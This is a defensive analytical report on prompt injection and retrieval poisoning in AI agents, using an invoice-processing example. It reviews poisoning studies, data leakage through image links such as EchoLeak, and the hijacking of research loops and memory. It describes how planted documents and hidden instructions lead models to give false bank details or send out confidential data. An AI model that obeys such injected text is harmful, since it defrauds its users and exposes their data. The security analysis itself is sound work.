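These scores show that developers build applications with high autonomy and low risk, and others with low autonomy and high risk. They are less useful for judging how dangerous a particular application is. Claude rated each call in isolation, so it would miss a theft carried out through a harmless-looking search followed by a harmless-looking message. The risk score also covers harm of any kind, not only harm from injection. Some averages are surprising, too. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading got 2.2 for risk, half the score for displaying medical records, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

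### Scales that combine autonomy with permissions

In late 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which defines agency as the range of actions a system may take and autonomy as its freedom to decide and act without human intervention. AWS notes that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, but both increase together across the matrix's four scopes, from none to limited, high and full.

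AWS explains the scopes with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1, the agent finds a free time and a person makes the booking. In Scope 2, the agent books the meeting after the user approves. In Scope 3, it books without asking for approval. In Scope 4, it reads the summary of an earlier meeting, sees that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a slot without being asked. The agent gains write access to the calendar in Scope 2, and that access stays the same afterward. Scope 3 removes the approval step, and Scope 4 also removes the user's request.

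Some applications don't fit on such a scale. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) describes a fraud detector that monitors a company's payments continuously and starts its own investigations, but can only flag a transaction for a person to review. Its independence suggests Scope 4, but its read-only access suggests Scope 1. The invoice pipeline that pays without approval doesn't fit either. Its steps are fixed enough for Scope 1, but AWS allows changes without approval only from Scope 3 up, and it describes Scope 3 in terms of dynamic planning.

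Misclassifying an application can lead to the wrong remedy. Requiring approval for every change would not help the fraud detector, which makes no changes. It needs limits on how much it can read and where its output can go. Reducing autonomy can't help the payment pipeline, which has none, but taking the payee from trusted records might.

Huang also objects to AWS's name for Scope 1, "no agency", because a read-only agent still chooses what to look up and can expose what it finds. This matters for prompt injection because an agent with no write access can still leak data through the web addresses it opens.

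Huang's alternative is a grid with three types of data access and three degrees of independence. But he then scores access and independence from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores, which combines the two into one number again. The fraud detector gets 1 × 3 = 3, and an agent that can read and write but needs human approval gets 3 × 1 = 3, although Huang calls the risks of these two kinds of agents fundamentally different.

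Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, rates programs' autonomy from zero to three stars in *What are agents?*, part of the documentation for its smolagents software library. A program gets no stars if the model's output never affects the order of its steps. It gets one star if the model chooses between two branches, two if the model chooses which function to run or whether a loop continues, and three if the model can start other agents or write its own code as it works.

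NVIDIA says that this scale combines the complexity of a program's flow with the risks of tool use. This is true of the top level, where a model that writes code can create new tools for itself. The lower levels mostly leave permissions out, so a model that chooses a function gets two stars whether the function checks the weather or transfers money. Hugging Face uses the stars to explain what agents are, not to rate their security. It advises developers to code the whole workflow themselves if a predetermined one can handle every request.

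Single scales remain in use because people can apply them in practice. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework for ExxonMobil, where lawyers and risk specialists review applications alongside engineers. They argue that teams risk applying an overly complex framework inconsistently, or ignoring it, and they chose five levels of permitted autonomy. They mainly want to separate what a system can do from what the company lets it do, but their permission scale still combines independence with write access. An agent at the second level only gives advice, one at the third acts under supervision, and one at the fourth may take irreversible actions without approval for each step.

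A single level also helps a team decide what to do next. AWS lists controls for each scope and recommends that organisations start with Scope 1 or 2 and move up as they gain experience. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes the matrix as a way to match the rigour of controls to a system's autonomy level. A full description of an agent's design would be far harder to turn into such lists. Kim and colleagues distinguish seven design features and illustrate each with three levels, which makes 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. They add that the features are separate in concept but can depend on one another in practice. A single scale loses little information when the features rise together.

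Reviewers can make a single scale safer by placing each application according to its highest-ranking feature. The fraud detector would then get Scope 4's controls, including some it doesn't need, and the payment pipeline would get Scope 3's controls instead of Scope 1's lighter ones. Reviewers can also assess autonomy and permissions separately without building a grid. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency does this, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*. The agency's recommended risk assessment has separate steps for the system's autonomy level, for threats, and for the risks that come with the agent's capabilities. Taint tracing can help with the threat step.

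## How exposed are fixed pipelines and retrieval systems?

A developer could build the invoice program as a fixed pipeline with five steps:

1. Code takes the attachment from an incoming email and converts it to text.
2. A model call extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account.
3. Code finds the purchase order and compares the amounts.
4. Another model call labels the invoice "routine" or "query" and writes a short summary.
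5. Code saves a draft entry for a clerk to approve.

If an attachment contains a hidden instruction, the extraction call reads it and may return a false amount or account number. If the labelling call also receives text from the attachment, the instruction may change the label or make the summary leave out a discrepancy. NVIDIA advises developers to assume that anyone who can feed hostile data into a system can at least influence its responses.

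The instruction can't make the program skip the comparison, open another supplier's file or email anyone, because the code never gives the model those choices. Even if the model followed the instruction completely, it could only return text to the next step.

The code can restrict that text further by accepting only a number as the amount and only the two permitted labels. This keeps stray instructions out of later steps, but a false number in the right format still gets through. To catch it, the code must compare it with something the attacker didn't write, such as the purchase order or the bank details on file.

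A false account number printed openly on an invoice can have the same effect as an injected instruction, so injection matters more where the model is supposed to use judgement. For example, if the labelling call has to flag suspicious-looking invoices, a planted instruction may suppress the flag.

### When the last step acts without a check

The same pipeline becomes much more dangerous if its last step pays every invoice labelled "routine". The attacker still can't choose a tool, but the program already includes a payment step, and the model's output now determines whether it pays and how much. NVIDIA considers a data flow particularly risky when it passes through an LLM between an untrusted source and a sensitive tool. A hijacked model may return whatever the attacker asked for, unlike conventional code, which transforms its input as the developer specified.

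Payments are only one example. Microsoft's (2025) account of its defences against indirect injection describes applications that run code or send messages for a user. A hijacked application may run the attacker's commands with the user's permissions, or send colleagues a fraudulent link. The message will pass the usual checks for forged senders because it comes from the user's account. Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

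An unattended pipeline also treats every invoice the same way, so an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it until somebody notices the losses. When a clerk reviews the output, the worst likely result is a misleading draft, but a clerk who approves drafts without opening the invoices adds little protection.

### The invoice task as a retrieval system

Some of the clerk's questions don't fit a fixed form, such as whether a supplier has told the company about a new bank account or whether the contract allows a late fee. A retrieval system can answer them from stored contracts, purchase orders, old invoices and correspondence.

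A retrieval system first indexes its documents by collecting them, splitting them into chunks and converting each chunk into a vector. Anyone who wrote or altered one of those documents has in effect written to the store, even without an account on the system. *Confundo* (2026) points out that splitting can break up a planted passage and make it harder to retrieve. But planted content can also persist across questions and sessions, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A hostile invoice affects one run in the pipeline, but in the store it may affect every later question about that supplier.

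When the clerk asks a question, the system gives the model the *k* chunks that match it most closely. Nobody adds anything to the store during retrieval, but whoever wrote the documents still influences which chunks the model receives, because how well a chunk matches depends on its wording.

The model then reads the question and the retrieved chunks together in one context and answers from them. Normally nothing is written to the store at this step either, but some applications save their answers for later retrieval. In those applications, if the model is misled once, its answer becomes a source for later ones.

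Most of the exposure therefore depends on whose documents the system indexes.

| Store | Who can write to it | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Curated internal store | Staff who approve documents, including a dishonest insider | Signed contracts and verified bank details |
| Shared workspace | Staff, and outsiders who can email or upload files | Supplier correspondence and attachments |
| Open web | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Supplier websites and business directories |

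A curated store is only as safe as the checks on what enters it. If staff approve a supplier's 80-page contract without reading the annexes, the supplier has put unchecked text into the store. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, also mentions attackers who compromise a source that supplies a store's documents.

On the open web, attackers can create their own pages or edit other people's. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But a system that searches only the web may have no private data to leak. A shared workspace is riskier in this respect because it holds text from outsiders alongside confidential files, and users may assume everything in it is internal.

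### Five planted documents and a 90% success rate

Zou and colleagues ran the best-known test of a poisoned store and reported success rates of about 90%. They planted five texts for each targeted question in three collections, each containing between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the false statement the attacker had chosen. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded for 97 of 100 questions on a collection drawn from Wikipedia.

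The tested system retrieved five texts per question, the same number the attacker had planted. On the Wikipedia collection, about 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model rarely had a genuine source to compare them with. Korn objects that such a test doesn't measure whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence. The test does show how little of a collection an attacker needs to control, since the attacker planted only five texts per question among 2.7 million.

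The attacker in this experiment knew the exact question and could add texts to the store, but couldn't read the store or query the model. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023.

Most of the planted texts contained false facts and no instructions, so the attack is not prompt injection in the strict sense. The model answered from the documents, as the developer intended. For comparison, Zou and colleagues also planted instructions telling the model what to answer. These succeeded for 62%, 71% and 93% of questions on the three collections. Both attacks rely on text planted in the collection, and either could give a clerk the wrong bank account.

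### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The original planted texts work less well on newer models. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) reused them in *GuardRAG*, planting five texts per question and retrieving ten. Llama-2-13B, one of the models from the original experiment, repeated the false answer for 77% to 87% of questions, depending on the collection. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did so for 23% to 40%.

Instructions from the developer can help too. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that the average success rate of earlier poisoning methods fell from 82.3% to 22.3% when the system told the model to scrutinise retrieved text. The models often rejected the false claim or corrected it from their own knowledge. This defence should work better for general knowledge than for a supplier's bank account number, which a model is unlikely to have learned in training.

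A better-written planted text can undo much of this progress. Korn tested GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, on 921 questions in a system that retrieved ten passages, with one planted document per question. He kept only questions for which the system could retrieve a correct source. Without an attack, it answered 92% of them correctly. The system gave the false answer to 83.0% of the questions when the planted document was optimised to be retrieved and persuasive, and to 32.8% when it was an ordinary false passage.

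The success rate is roughly *r* × *m*, where *r* is the probability that the system retrieves the planted text and *m* is the probability that the retrieved text misleads the model. For the ordinary passage, *r* was about 61.5% and *m* was 52.1%, which gives 32%. For the optimised document, *r* was about 100% and *m* was 83.0%. If the system had always retrieved the ordinary passage, its success rate would presumably have risen from about 33% to about 52%. The other 31 points of the optimised document's advantage came from its content, which misled the model more often once retrieved.

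This helps to explain how one document could do more damage in Korn's test than five did to GPT-4o. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, though. Jiao and colleagues counted any answer that contained the false statement, while Korn excluded answers that also gave the correct one. Korn's stricter count makes his result more worrying, but he tested only one model and one collection in this way. (A version that could search repeatedly was misled less often.)

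The ordinary passage also matters because Korn meant it to represent the errors and outdated documents that companies accumulate without any attacker. An old letter listing a closed bank account could have the same effect on the clerk's answer.

All of these attackers wrote their texts for particular questions. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) instead tested 50 requests that its poisoned items were not written for. The store, which was used to help a model write code, held 85 poisoned items among 12,053 harmless ones. The system retrieved a poisoned item for only eight of the requests (*r* = 16%), and the attack succeeded for six of those eight (*m* = 75%).

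The attacker's ignorance of the question therefore protects a store far more than the model's judgement does. The invoice system gets little of this protection because its questions are easy to guess. A dishonest supplier can be fairly sure that someone will ask which account to pay, and can put their own company's name in the document.

### Do chunking, reranking and filters help?

Many commercial systems process documents more than the early experiments did, using another model to rerank the similarity search results before choosing which ones to pass to the LLM. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that the success of existing attacks varied greatly with chunk size and reranking method, so a rate measured on a simple system may not apply to these systems. It also presents an attack designed for systems with these steps, which worked substantially better than the existing ones.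 *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that reranking helps but doesn't stop attacks adapted to it.

Jiao and colleagues' filter looks for groups of unusually similar retrieved documents, since texts planted for the same question tend to be alike. It scores each group by its size, compactness and relevance to the question, then removes the most suspicious one. With the filter, the original attack succeeded for 0% to 8% of questions against GPT-4o and 0% to 6% against GPT-5. An attacker who knew about the filter and could test texts against it still succeeded for 23% of questions against Llama-2-13B, compared with 77% without the filter.

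An accounts department would have particular trouble with this method. It removes only groups of three or more documents, so it isn't suited to catching a single forged letter. It can also mistake legitimate documents that agree with each other for a coordinated attack. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean store, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The method might make the same mistake with a year of similar monthly invoices from one supplier.

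Some defences made the attack more successful. *InstructRAG*, which has the model explain how the retrieved documents support its answer, raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 30% to 87% on one collection. A plausible reason is that up to half of the retrieved documents were planted, and all of the planted ones supported the same false answer.

### How a read-only application can send data

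Planted text can also make a retrieval system leak what it reads, even if it has no tool for sending messages or changing files. "Read-only" usually describes the permissions on the documents, not everything that happens when the application displays an answer.

Microsoft distinguishes several ways data can leak by how much the user has to do. As in the Copilot Cowork case, an image can send data out as soon as the user's software loads it, while a link requires the user to click. If the application has a tool for fetching web pages, the model can send the data itself in a page request. Even a tool that transmits no text can leak one bit of information if an attacker can observe whether the model called it.

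To leak data through an image or link, the model only has to write an address in its answer, and the user's software sends the data. A developer who reviews only the list of tools will therefore miss both channels. The invoice pipeline has the same weakness if the clerk's screen displays images in the summaries, but it exposes less data. An injected instruction there can reach only what the code put into that model call, perhaps one invoice and one purchase order. In the retrieval system, the clerk's question may bring a confidential contract into the same context as a hostile email.

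Some injections don't leak data, and Microsoft counts one as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by exposing data or causing an unintended action. Microsoft limits the damage by restricting which files Copilot can use and by blocking known leakage routes in code. It blocked the image route in one product after security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it, and it also blocked some untrusted links.

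### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data in this way. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats, so it works as a retrieval system over a shared workspace.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the conditions for the attack. The attacker had no access to Copilot or the company's systems and only had to email an employee who used Copilot. The employee then had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Copilot could read whatever that employee could read, and the employee's software loaded outside content when it displayed the answer. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

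Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but its answer could trigger a request that carried confidential data to the attacker. This was possible despite several safeguards, including a filter for injected instructions and another for links in answers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the exposed data could have included chat histories, Teams conversations, and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told the publication that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk.

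Microsoft's advisory, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, partly because it did not count the flaw as crossing from one security domain into another. Both organisations scored the flaw as causing a serious loss of confidentiality without any action by the user.

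Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and the repair took about five months. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It published the advisory on 11 June.

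There is no evidence that the flaw harmed any customer. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before customers were affected, and Gruss knew of no customer that attackers had targeted. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its entry of 14 June. Outsiders can't inspect the logs of a service that Microsoft hosts, so this conclusion depends largely on what the company says. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, "real-world" refers to the product, since the known attack was a demonstration by researchers. Their paper is a case study based on public information and doesn't reproduce the attack.

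Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of the data thefts already reported in other products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot itself, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a hostile email could lead Copilot to put private data in a link. That attack still needed the user to click. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another command-injection flaw in almost the same words, without specifying whether it involved prompt injection.

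Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed by design if Copilot had never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest grouping sources by trust level and drawing each answer from only one group. This would work for an employee asking about next year's budget, but it would be harder to apply to invoices, because a clerk needs to compare what the supplier sent with the company's own records.

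## What changes when the model runs its own search loop or makes its own plan?

Some questions about an invoice take more than one search. When a new supplier sends its first bill, the clerk may want to know whether the company exists, who owns it and whether other customers have complained. Each search depends on what the last one found, so the clerk hands the job to a program that can search, read the results and search again.

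Such programs commonly run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. The model first writes a short piece of reasoning, for example that it needs the supplier's registered address. It then acts by calling a tool, such as a search of the company register. The program adds the result, called the observation, to the model's context, and the model reasons again. Developers call this pattern ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting".

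*SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop mathematically. In simplified form, let *M*(*t*) be everything in the model's working memory at step *t*. The probability that the model picks a given action next depends on *M*(*t*). If the action is a search, *M*(*t* + 1) is *M*(*t*) plus the search result. The loop ends when the model picks the action "stop" or reaches a step limit.

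The loop therefore exposes the application to more outside text, because each round can bring in new pages, and whatever the model reads in one round can steer what it reads or does in later ones. For example, deep research agents, such as those from OpenAI and Google, search the web at length and write a report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents retrieve material tens to hundreds of times per session, while an ordinary retrieval system does so once per question.

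### Repeated exposure

Suppose that a share *q* of the pages an agent reads carries an injection, and that each injection succeeds with probability *s*. (Here *q* has a different meaning than it did earlier.) A page then hijacks the agent with probability *qs*. If the pages are independent of one another, the earlier formula for repeated attempts puts the chance of at least one success over *n* pages at

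1 − (1 − *qs*)^*n*.

If *q* and *s* are both 1%, the chance is about 0.2% for 20 pages and 9.5% for 1,000. These 1% values are hypothetical.

When the result is small, it is close to *n* × *q* × *s*, so the total number of pages matters more than how they are divided between runs. An office that runs 50 searches of 20 pages each has the same 9.5% chance of at least one successful injection as one that runs a single search of 1,000 pages. A loop raises the exposure of a single task, but a simple retrieval system in constant use can reach the same exposure over many searches.

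Independence is a strong assumption, partly because agents keep returning to the same pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave three open-source research agents 176 questions in 11 topic groups. Sites with user-written content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, accounted for 17% to 23% of the URLs retrieved, and a small number of pages came up repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in the product-comparison group. If an attacker planted an injection in a page like that, many runs on the topic would be exposed together.

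Whether one injection succeeds is also correlated with whether the next one does. If a model always ignores a certain text, ten copies of it are no more dangerous than one, but the formula counts them as ten separate chances and so overstates the risk. The formula understates the risk when a planted page leads the agent to search for something that mostly appears on the attacker's other pages, because the share *q* then rises during the run.

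The formula also assumes that one successful injection is enough. That fits an attack that makes an agent send out a file, but if the attacker wants to change a report's conclusion, everything else the agent reads also influences the result, so additional pages without injections may reduce the attacker's chances.

### Research loops that can only report

In the supplier check, the program might only be able to search the public web and write a report, with no access to company files. The main danger is then a slanted or false report, such as a favourable assessment of a dishonest supplier.

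Luo and colleagues tested how planted pages affect such reports. They invented products in 20 categories, with one clearly best product in each, and built an agent that searched in three rounds. They ran it on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. Without an attack, it always recommended the best product. The attacker used three pages to try to make it recommend a different product.

| What the three planted pages contained | Attacker's product won, many honest pages | Attacker's product won, few honest pages |
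|---|---|---|
| Praise for the product | 0 of 100 runs | 6 of 100 runs |
| The same praise, plus an instruction to AI systems | 5 of 100 runs | 1 of 100 runs |
| An invented quality measure on which the product did well | 16 of 100 runs | 28 of 100 runs |

The agent read the pages of praise in every run and nearly always cited them, but other sources contradicted them. The added instruction had no statistically significant effect compared with no attack. The invented measure worked better because it changed what the agent searched for. In 88% of the runs with few honest pages, at least one later search mentioned the measure, which could lead the agent to the attacker's evidence about it. *FORGE* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which one early document steers the research plan and leads the agent to more planted evidence.

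Like the false facts planted in retrieval systems, the invented measure is not strictly prompt injection. But the loop added to the harm, because the agent ran a new search based on something it had read.

The rates varied widely by model. With few honest pages, the attacker's product won 47.5% of runs with Qwen3.8-Flash but only 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The setting also favoured the attacker in some ways, because the brands were fictitious, so the models had no training data about them to draw on, and the collection held only a few hundred pages. Three planted pages would normally be much harder to find on the open web.

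Zhang and colleagues avoided that difficulty by having the attacker edit a page that agents already used. They changed copies of search results, not the live web, and added as few as 13 words promoting a chosen product or business. The altered text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned what the attacker was promoting. Multiplying the lowest and the highest figures puts the overall rate between about 22% and 39% of runs. (The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of all reports, but the experiments measured it only where the altered text had arrived.)

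A mention is a weaker result than a first-place recommendation. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't run the full attack on the commercial products from OpenAI and Google without planting text on the live web. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of research and search agents and found none that had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial deep research product.

### How far injected text travels between steps

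A research agent usually rewrites its material several times before the user sees it. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, measured what happens to injected text during this rewriting. They tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches uploaded documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches and then writes a final report.

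The tools are read-only, and code sets the order of these steps and the number of rounds, so the assistant is closer to Level 2 on NVIDIA's scale than to a free-running research loop.

Ghosh and colleagues ran 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and repeated every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. In 14 scenarios, they inserted the hostile text directly into the search results, so they did not test whether the assistant would have retrieved it. In the other eight, the user typed the hostile request. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 at three points in the process.

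The mean score for hostile text in search results fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. The score for hostile requests from the user barely changed, going from 0.42 to 0.44. This is plausibly because each rewrite drops material that doesn't fit the topic, and the user's request defines the topic. The averages include partial successes, so 0.17 does not mean that 17% of attacks succeeded.

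Ghosh and colleagues write that the last two steps reduced the risk by 68% and 65%, but this doesn't match their mean scores, since two such reductions would leave a score of about 0.04. The numbers fit if 68% and 65% are the shares that remained after each step, because 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17. In that case, the two steps together removed a little over half of the effect.

Averages also hide individual successful attacks. In 12 of the 14 scenarios with hostile search results, the attack succeeded at least once. In one run, the final report included an image URL containing the test user's email address, so displaying the report could have sent that address to an outsider. An attack designed to copy its own instructions from step to step never succeeded.

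The study covers one product running one model, Nemotron Super 49B. GPT-4.1 judged many of the outcomes, and it agreed exactly with human reviewers on 77% of a sample of 99 reports. The fading may not carry over to a freer loop, where text that would not have reached the final report can still trigger another search.

### Research loops that can also read private files

The clerk's check would be more useful if the program could compare the supplier's public details with the company's contracts and correspondence. But the program would then have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because its search queries could carry private data out.

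An agent's search queries can reveal private information even without an attack. Luo and colleagues describe *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,001 research tasks that combine private company documents with the public web. Someone who saw only the agents' search queries could work out the purpose of the research and the answers to some private questions. Agents that performed better tended to put more context into their queries, so they leaked more.

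An attacker can use an injection to cause such a leak deliberately. Luo and colleagues' review also describes a demonstration by Rall and colleagues (2025) in which hidden instructions on a website got an agent with search tools to retrieve sensitive company data and send it to the attacker's server. Evidence of this kind is still thin, since only four of the 34 studies in the review dealt with confidentiality.

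Meta's one-way switch would prevent this sort of theft if the agent finished its web research before opening any company files. But that order would limit a research loop, because the agent might read a contract clause and need to look something up online, and it could no longer search the web after the switch.

### Plans made before and after reading

A planning agent could take over more of the clerk's job. Told to deal with this month's invoices, it might open the mailbox, list the new bills, find the matching purchase orders, search old correspondence for bank details and draft questions to suppliers. How far an injected instruction can redirect this work depends heavily on when the agent makes its plan.

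Suppose the clerk asks the agent to compare one invoice with a named purchase order and draft a reply. The agent can plan every step from that request: read the attachment, open the order, compare the amounts and write the draft. If the application then allows only those steps, an instruction in the attachment can't add a search of the payroll files, but it can still falsify the amount or the wording of the reply, as it could in a fixed pipeline.

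If the clerk instead asks the agent to handle whatever suppliers have written about, the agent can't know the steps until it has read the emails. A request to update an address calls for different tools from a complaint about a late payment. The supplier's text therefore legitimately affects what the agent does next, which makes it hard to separate out any illegitimate influence.

Writing a plan first offers little protection if the agent can depart from it. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes systems that draw up an outline and then run an ordinary ReAct loop, so the model still chooses its actions while reading untrusted results. In the paper's stricter designs, the model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside data. That data then enters the program only as values and can't create new actions.

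Developers have so far used these designs mainly where the agent has a small set of tools with known effects. An accounts program may meet that condition. Research is a poor fit because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a research plan depends on what the agent finds. (A later section considers committing to a plan as a defence.)

### Memory across sessions

Planning agents often keep notes from one task to the next. Mishra and colleagues describe a common form of long-term memory, which stores past experiences as vectors and retrieves the relevant ones later. This is retrieval over the agent's own history, so anyone whose text shapes a note has indirectly written to that memory.

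A note can also hide where its contents came from. Suppose the invoice agent reads a forged letter and records that a supplier has changed banks. Next month it may retrieve its own note without seeing the letter. Unless the application stored the source with the note, neither the agent nor the clerk can easily tell that the claim came from outside the company.

An agent with memory can load the same planted instruction in many sessions. If it loads the instruction in 20 later sessions and has, for illustration, a 1% chance of following it in each, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, assuming the sessions are independent. They are far from independent because they share a model and a text, and the true figure could be as low as 1% if the agent responds the same way in every session. The earlier tests of Claude Code also showed that an instruction can lose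 its effect over several sessions or take effect only after a delay.

Ghosh and colleagues list "memory poisoning" among the risks they tested, and it received comparatively low scores. But both scenarios in that category involved attempts to put false facts into a single report. The researchers did not check in either scenario whether a false note survived into another session, and they leave detecting such delayed effects to future work.

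### Does the position of an injection matter?

Two 2026 studies compared loops with different features, but neither tested a fixed pipeline on the same tasks.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, moved an injection between the first and fifth tool results. The study comprised 460 trials over 20 office scenarios, such as finding a file or checking a calendar. An attack counted as successful if the agent called a tool with the attacker's chosen address, file or other target. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 20 trials per position:

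| Tool result with the injection | Trials that reached it | Successful attacks | Success rate once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The overall success rate fell from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second and 10% at the third, mostly because agents finished before they reached the injection. In the seven trials that reached it at the second position, the injection succeeded four times, compared with about 4.7 expected if agents had followed it as often as at the first.

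Rashidi suggests that agents may also resist better once they have read several harmless results. The last column is consistent with this but includes very few trials. No task needed more than three tools, so an agent reached the fourth or fifth position only by making extra calls. The drop therefore offers little reassurance about a research loop that reads 50 pages and routinely reaches later positions.

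Changing the maximum number of turns from five to three or seven made almost no difference because the agents usually finished within three turns.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, followed no injections in 100 trials. At the first position, it answered without calling a tool in nine trials, and called tools but didn't follow the injection in the other 11. Rashidi predicts that its injection success rate would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use tools in every trial. The data give little support for that, because zero successes in 11 trials imply a rate of at most about 24%, at 95% confidence.

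The tool results were simulated, and each scenario ran only once per condition. Rashidi also found a coding error that kept the injection from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and position. Those trials count as cases where the agent never received the injection, which may exaggerate the effect of position. Success at the first position ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the wording of the injection.

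### Does the design of the loop matter?

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, September 2026) compared three agent designs. A ReAct agent reasons before each action. A Reflexion agent drafts a plan, criticises it and revises it. A Tree-of-Thoughts agent develops several alternatives and picks the best. Wang tested the designs with GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4 on six tasks and three types of attack. The agents could flag a suspicious step but continued anyway.

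| Loop design | Runs | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 54 | 50.0% | 37% to 63% |
| Reflexion | 45 | 64.4% | 51% to 78% |
| Tree-of-Thoughts | 54 | 64.8% | 52% to 78% |

Wang attributes ReAct's lower rate to the reasoning before each action, where the model often identified the planted step as out of place. This is plausible, but the intervals overlap considerably, so chance could account for the gap.

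The attacker in this comparison also had unusual access. Wang assumed the attacker could write a harmful step directly into the agent's plan and restore it after every revision, which is closer to tampering with the application than to sending it a hostile email. This assumption also weakens another of Wang's findings, that none of 217 runs returned to a clean plan within ten rounds of reflection, because the attacker kept restoring the step.

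When Wang put the hostile text in a tool's output instead, the usual route for indirect injection, the attack succeeded in two of 110 runs (1.8%). These attacks used four prepared templates, so an attacker who adapted the text to the task might do better. Even so, the rates of 50% to 65% show how agents handle a plan that someone has already corrupted, and are little evidence of how easily a web page or an invoice could corrupt it.

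## What does write access add?

Write access removes the chance for a person to catch an agent's error before it does harm. Suppose planted text causes a research agent to write a false report on a supplier. If the agent can only write reports, the error does no harm until somebody relies on it, and a clerk may stop the attack by noticing a wrong address or asking a colleague. If the agent can also pay the supplier, the money may be gone before the clerk opens the report, even if the planted text and the model's error are identical.

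Suppose injections falsify the bank account on 100 invoices of $1,000 each. If the program only reports to a clerk, who catches 80 of them before paying, the company loses $20,000. If the program pays at once, the company can only try to recover the money afterwards, and it loses $70,000 if the bank gets back 30%.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, makes a similar point in its 2026 list for LLM applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP as saying that if people or programs act on what a model writes, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". OWASP was writing about misinformation, which includes a model's own mistakes. Willison worries more about injection than about such mistakes. One reason to agree with him is that an attacker can target the most important file, while a mistake may delete any file.

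### Seven kinds of write access

An application without write access can still leak data, as EchoLeak showed. Write access adds kinds of harm that depend on what the agent can change.

| What the agent can change or do | Can someone undo it? | How far it spreads | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and scratch files | Yes, by deleting them | Nowhere until a person or program uses them | The user, mostly in lost time |
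| The user's own records | Usually, from a backup or earlier version | The user's later work | The user |
| Shared systems, such as a company's ledger | Often, but others may already have acted on the change | Everyone who relies on the system | Colleagues and customers |
| Messages to others | Rarely, though the user can send a correction | Recipients, and anyone they forward it to | Recipients, the apparent sender, and anyone whose data the message contains |
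| Running code | Depends on the code | Anything the machine and its credentials can reach | Potentially anyone in this table |
| Money | Sometimes, if the bank acts in time | Up to the balance or spending limit | Usually the account holder |
| Physical devices | The setting, but not always the damage | People and property near the device | Anyone nearby |

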